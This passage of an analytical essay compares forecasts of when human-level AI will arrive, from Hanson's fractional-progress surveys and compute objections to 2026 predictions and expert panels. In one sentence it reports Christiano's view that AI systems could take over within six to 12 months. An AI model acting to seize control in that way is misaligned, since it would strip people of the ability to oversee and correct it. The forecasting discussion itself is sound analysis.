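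The experts don't seem to have been measuring the same thing. Solving a constraint problem means finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, as when making a timetable without clashes. Faltings and Kautz said that programs had already matched or beaten people at this 20 years earlier, while Rossi thought work on constraint reasoning had come only 10% of the way. Perhaps she included identifying the constraints, which people usually do before the program starts.

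Hanson's choice of 20 years also mattered. He noted that over 30 years progress had slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning was "such a big advance". The example is awkward for Hanson, who doubts the importance of large steps. If one book can change a field's measured pace, 20 years may be too short a period to measure it.

### Why two surveys differ by centuries

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied Hanson's division to about 15 replies he had collected and to a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. That survey asked how long respondents had worked in their field and what fraction of the distance to human level the field had covered in that time. AI Impacts divided the years by the fraction, then subtracted the years already worked and the years between the survey and 2020. A 2012 reply of 5% over 20 years, such as Mitchell's,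 gives 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

| Sample | Respondents | Median wait, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their area | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in their area | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 years |

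Hanson suggested that the gap might exist because he asked only people with 20 years' experience. Restricting the 2016 survey to people with that much experience closes part of the gap, but leaves only eight respondents. The choice of fields probably matters too. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, while Hanson's sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Those fields might be necessary for human-level AI, or machine learning might make them obsolete as separate fields.

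Senior researchers may give longer estimates because they remember earlier periods of exaggerated hope, but acceleration alone could produce the same pattern. If the distance a field has covered doubles every five years and stands at 25% in 2016, the field will reach human level in 2026. A researcher who started in 1996, when the field stood at 1.6%, has seen it cover 24% of the distance that remained then, and by Hanson's division expects to wait another 64 years. A colleague who started in 2011, at 12.5%, has seen it cover 14% of the remaining distance in five years and expects to wait another 30. Both reported accurately what they saw, but both estimates are far longer than the actual wait of ten years, and the senior researcher's is further off.

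In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating. In Hanson's sample, AI Impacts counted four people who saw acceleration (44% of those who answered), three who saw a steady pace and two who saw a slowdown. Neither group's answers provide much support for projecting a constant rate over centuries.

The 2016 answers also look like rough impressions. Researchers who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a median wait of 32 years, while those who answered for narrower areas implied 44, though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do. But when the survey asked researchers directly when there would be a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence had arrived, their median answer was also 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts adds that other ways of asking gave less consistent answers.

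All these calculations assume that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. Half of the fields could still be below human level at that point, so this standard is much lower than requiring AI to do nearly all the mental work people do.

### The compute objection

The strongest criticism of Hanson's division is that it assumes the compute available for AI research will keep growing for the next 372 years as it did in the 20 years his experts described. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, made this criticism in an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI forecasting. Compute grew roughly a thousandfold in those 20 years. Repeating that growth over the 18.6 such periods in 372 years would multiply compute by about 10^56.

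Xu's own calculation gives a slightly lower figure. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year for 372 years and spending on the largest training run grows with it, developers will have about 10^5 times as much money to spend. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar will buy about 10^48 times as much computing. Together, these increases would give developers 10^53 times more compute. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run at the end of the period would use about 10^76.

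Xu knew that computing can't physically become that cheap. He wanted to show that, if compute contributes to progress, Hanson's figures imply that human-level AI needs vastly more computation than evolution used to produce human brains. Since evolution needed less, he concluded that the experts' percentages can't be a sound basis for a straight-line projection.

The objection is weaker against shorter estimates. For the 142 years implied by the senior researchers of 2016, the same method gives a training run of about 10^43 operations, which Xu considered extremely high but more arguable. Estimates of a few decades have a different problem, because they come from people who had watched the compute used for the largest systems grow about tenfold a year, a rate nobody could sustain for 30 years.

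Xu uses savings to explain how sensible people could give such misleading percentages. If you invest $1 at 10% a year, you will need about 242 years to reach $10 billion. After 217 years you have $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, so you might reasonably say you are 10% of the way there. Dividing 217 by 10% gives a total of about 2,170 years, roughly nine times the true figure, because the last $9 billion takes only another 24 years. If you instead measure progress by the logarithm of your balance, you are 10% of the way there when you have $10, after 24 years, and dividing 24 by 10% gives about the right total.

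The experts' percentages may be more like the balance than its logarithm. Someone who judges a translation program by how useful its translations are will report almost no progress while it goes from hopeless to merely bad, even if much of the necessary research happens in those years. But the example works only if progress on the experts' scale accelerates, and of the nine people in Hanson's sample who commented on the pace, five had noticed no acceleration. Xu has to assume that they would have seen it later.

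Hanson has tied AI progress to economic growth rather than to calendar time. He reasoned that 300 years is about 20 doublings of the world economy, and that if the economy started doubling every month, the last ten doublings' worth of AI progress would take ten months. His survey should therefore give earlier dates whenever inputs grow faster than they did before 2012. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume for training compute, 4.2-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes just under five years. If each such increase covers 5% of the distance, as in the typical reply to Hanson's survey, the remaining 95% takes about 91 years. If it covers 10%, the remaining 90% takes about 43. Compute can't keep growing that fast for so long, but the same survey replies that gave two to four centuries now give dates within this century or close to it.

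### If ideas are the limit

Hanson's defenders can reply that ideas, rather than compute, limit AI progress. If human-level AI depends on discoveries that people make by thinking, most of the extra compute in Xu's calculation would not affect the date, and the absurd amount of compute would be no reason to reject Hanson's estimate.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave some support to this reply in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Researchers built AlexNet with two graphics chips. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64, which Sutskever thought equivalent to about two of today's chips. He said the industry now had "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

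Patel objected that the Transformer had become famous only after people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also said that some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but couldn't convince anyone, because their computers could run only tiny demonstrations. So somebody may think of an important method with little compute, while the field needs a lot of it to find out which of many methods is important. Hanson has similarly written that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore until hardware improves, which makes it difficult for him to use this reply.

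If ideas are the limit, the formula for growing effort applies to the number of researchers looking for them instead of to chips. That number has also grown quickly since 2012, so assuming a constant pace would still need justification, such as each new idea being harder to find than the last.

Later events offer a partial check on the survey. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% would put human-level language processing in about 2093, and Kautz's 10% would put it in about 2196. By late 2026, language models translate, summarise and answer questions better than most people can. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that GPT-6 Astra can also format a legal contract and draft a tax return from a wage statement.

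Robotics has moved more slowly. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist and AI forecaster Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Dollar's estimate of under 1% for robotic grasping therefore looks less mistaken than the language estimates, although it too implied a wait of many centuries. The language estimates matter more for human-level AI, which concerns mental work.

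### Counting the missing breakthroughs

Leading researchers now often describe the remaining distance as a number of missing discoveries. Hassabis, for example, puts it at one or two breakthroughs, with a 50% chance of success by the end of the decade. At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that programming and mathematics are easier to automate, partly because a machine can check the answers, while in the natural sciences researchers may have to run an experiment to test a prediction. He thought it was much harder still for AI to come up with a good question or theory.

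Taken literally, Hassabis's figures imply a rate of discovery. If one discovery is missing and has a 50% chance of arriving within four years, the average wait for it is 5.8 years. If two are missing and researchers have to make them in order, each must take 2.4 years on average. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, so the gaps were about five and seven years. His forecast fits that record if one discovery of this size is missing, but if two are missing, he must expect discoveries to come more than twice as fast as before. That is possible, since far more people and compute are now devoted to finding them.

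His estimates grew shorter during 2026. 澎湃新闻 reports that in April he thought artificial general intelligence was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and by October he said two to three. It attributes the last change partly to results at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs.

24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives Hassabis's new date for AGI as 2028 or 2029, and adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. So he brought his date forward even though he thought important problems were unsolved.

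Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and compute. He told Patel that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and people learn quickly even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He inferred that people have some better general principle of learning. He said he had opinions about what it is but couldn't discuss them freely.

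He nevertheless expected AI that learns as people do within five to 20 years. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but that "something important" would still be missing. Progress on benchmarks therefore can't by itself show that he is wrong.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI alignment researcher, thinks that human-level AI will probably require several more significant ideas, comparable to gradient descent (the basic method for adjusting a neural network) or the concept of probability, and that many of them depend on earlier ones. He declines to say how many are missing and has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed. He also doubts that companies speed up this kind of progress much by hiring thousands of people, since many of those people work on variations of the same methods.

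He would start to put numbers on this with a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes the waiting time for a fixed number of equally hard steps in sequence. Suppose that one, three or ten insights are missing, with equal probability, and that each takes five years on average. The chance of having them all within ten years is 86% if one is missing, 32% if three are, and almost zero if ten are. The overall chance is about 40%, but there is also a 15% chance that the wait exceeds 50 years. Someone who doesn't know how many insights are missing should therefore take early dates seriously without being confident in them.

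Benson-Tilsen also criticises people who say that AI needs only one more thing, such as memory or self-play. The self-play that trained AlphaZero to play chess is much simpler than the play through which children learn, so a useful version of an idea isn't necessarily the version that human-level AI needs. This is a reasonable warning about Hassabis's "one or two", because a missing ingredient that sounds like one item may need several discoveries.

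### Those who think current methods are enough

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks it is settled that text models are "going to go to AGI," as he told Kantrowitz in April 2026 in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He considered himself 70–80% of the way there and expected the rest within a couple of years. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* notes that LeCun and Hassabis both dispute that language models alone will be enough.

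Brockman's percentage is the same kind of statement that Hanson collected, and the time left depends heavily on the starting point. Hanson's division gives another 23 years if AI researchers have covered 75% of the distance since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, but only about three and a half if they have covered it since OpenAI's founding in 2015. Brockman didn't give a starting point. Fried reported that by September Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, though he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition.

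He told Kantrowitz that a system meeting his definition would still be much better at some things than others, but could do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. His description of progress fits both sides of the argument about lumpiness. He said that around December 2025, new models went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, which felt like a leap to users even though the models had been improving continuously.

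Amodei expects a similarly early date because he thinks AI will speed up its own development. In the same Davos session, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that models good at programming and AI research would help build the next generation of models, which would help build the one after that. He could see this taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. He acknowledged that chip manufacturing and training time would limit how much the process could speed up. His argument doesn't depend on a large discovery, although AI researchers might make one along the way.

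### Small steps with early and late dates

Knowing whether a forecaster expects breakthroughs is no longer enough to guess their date. The dates in this table are only roughly comparable because they refer to different milestones.

| Forecaster | What remains | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs | 2028–2029 |
| Sutskever | A better principle of learning | 2030–2045 |
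| Benson-Tilsen | An unknown number of insights | No single date |
| Brockman | Improvement of current models | Possibly reached in 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Continued growth in the length of tasks AI can do | Mid-2028, for automated programming |
| Erdil | Many abilities, some of them slow to arrive | 2040, for full automation |
| Hanson | Many small improvements | About 2150 |

The clearest case of a forecast that combines small steps with an early date comes from the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecast relies largely on METR's measurements of how long a task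 AI systems can complete, and that length had been rising fairly steadily.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more than a year because he made modest revisions to two numbers, not because of a breakthrough. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the length of task that an automated coder must be able to complete, with an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The size of the shift is a reason to be careful with any date that depends on extending a curve.

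Christiano believes in gradual progress, and guessed that only about 10% of algorithmic progress comes from big jumps, but he now gives some of the earliest dates. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

Erdil started from similar premises but argued, in an essay for Epoch AI, for a later date, several decades away. He saw no existing trend that required AI to automate everything within two or three years, and he doubted that AI systems could set off runaway progress by improving software alone. He also expected trouble from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. Patel reported that by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was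 2040, only 14 years away. Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150 and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive within 30 years. This appears to be his latest clearly stated date, and he gave it when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the new demonstrations. He recalled leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that AI was close, and said similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950.

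He also proposed a better measure than demonstrations, the share of the world's spending on work that goes to AI. At the time, that share was very low and rising very slowly. Payments are harder to exaggerate than estimates of the percentage of the distance covered, but a low share can mislead in the same way as the savings balance. If AI's share were 0.1% and tripled every year, it would pass 50% in less than six years. The share's growth rate is what matters, and Hanson's impression that growth was slow dates from before most companies used language models.

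### A panel of forecasters in 2026

The most careful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected answers between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The survey defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

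The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

These dates assume arrival before 2100, so they make the panel look more confident than it was. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is only approximate, because the medians come from different questions, but it moves the date with an even chance from 2050 to the late 2050s.

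The wording may make the dates even later, because panelists had to predict when most of their colleagues would agree. Someone who expects such a system in 2035 might add several years for disagreement over whether it qualifies, and Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra suggests that people would disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report after critics pointed out that it had misinterpreted questions of this form.

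The institute also asked what would enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040, but its summary of the results gives only the dates. Two panelists who answered 2050 could therefore have had different reasons, one expecting decades of small improvements and the other a long wait for a discovery.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. When the survey began, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take people 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected them in 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight requires less than one and a half doublings, which would take under six months at Kokotajlo's rate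 and about ten months at METR's older rate of seven months per doubling.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Events the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.
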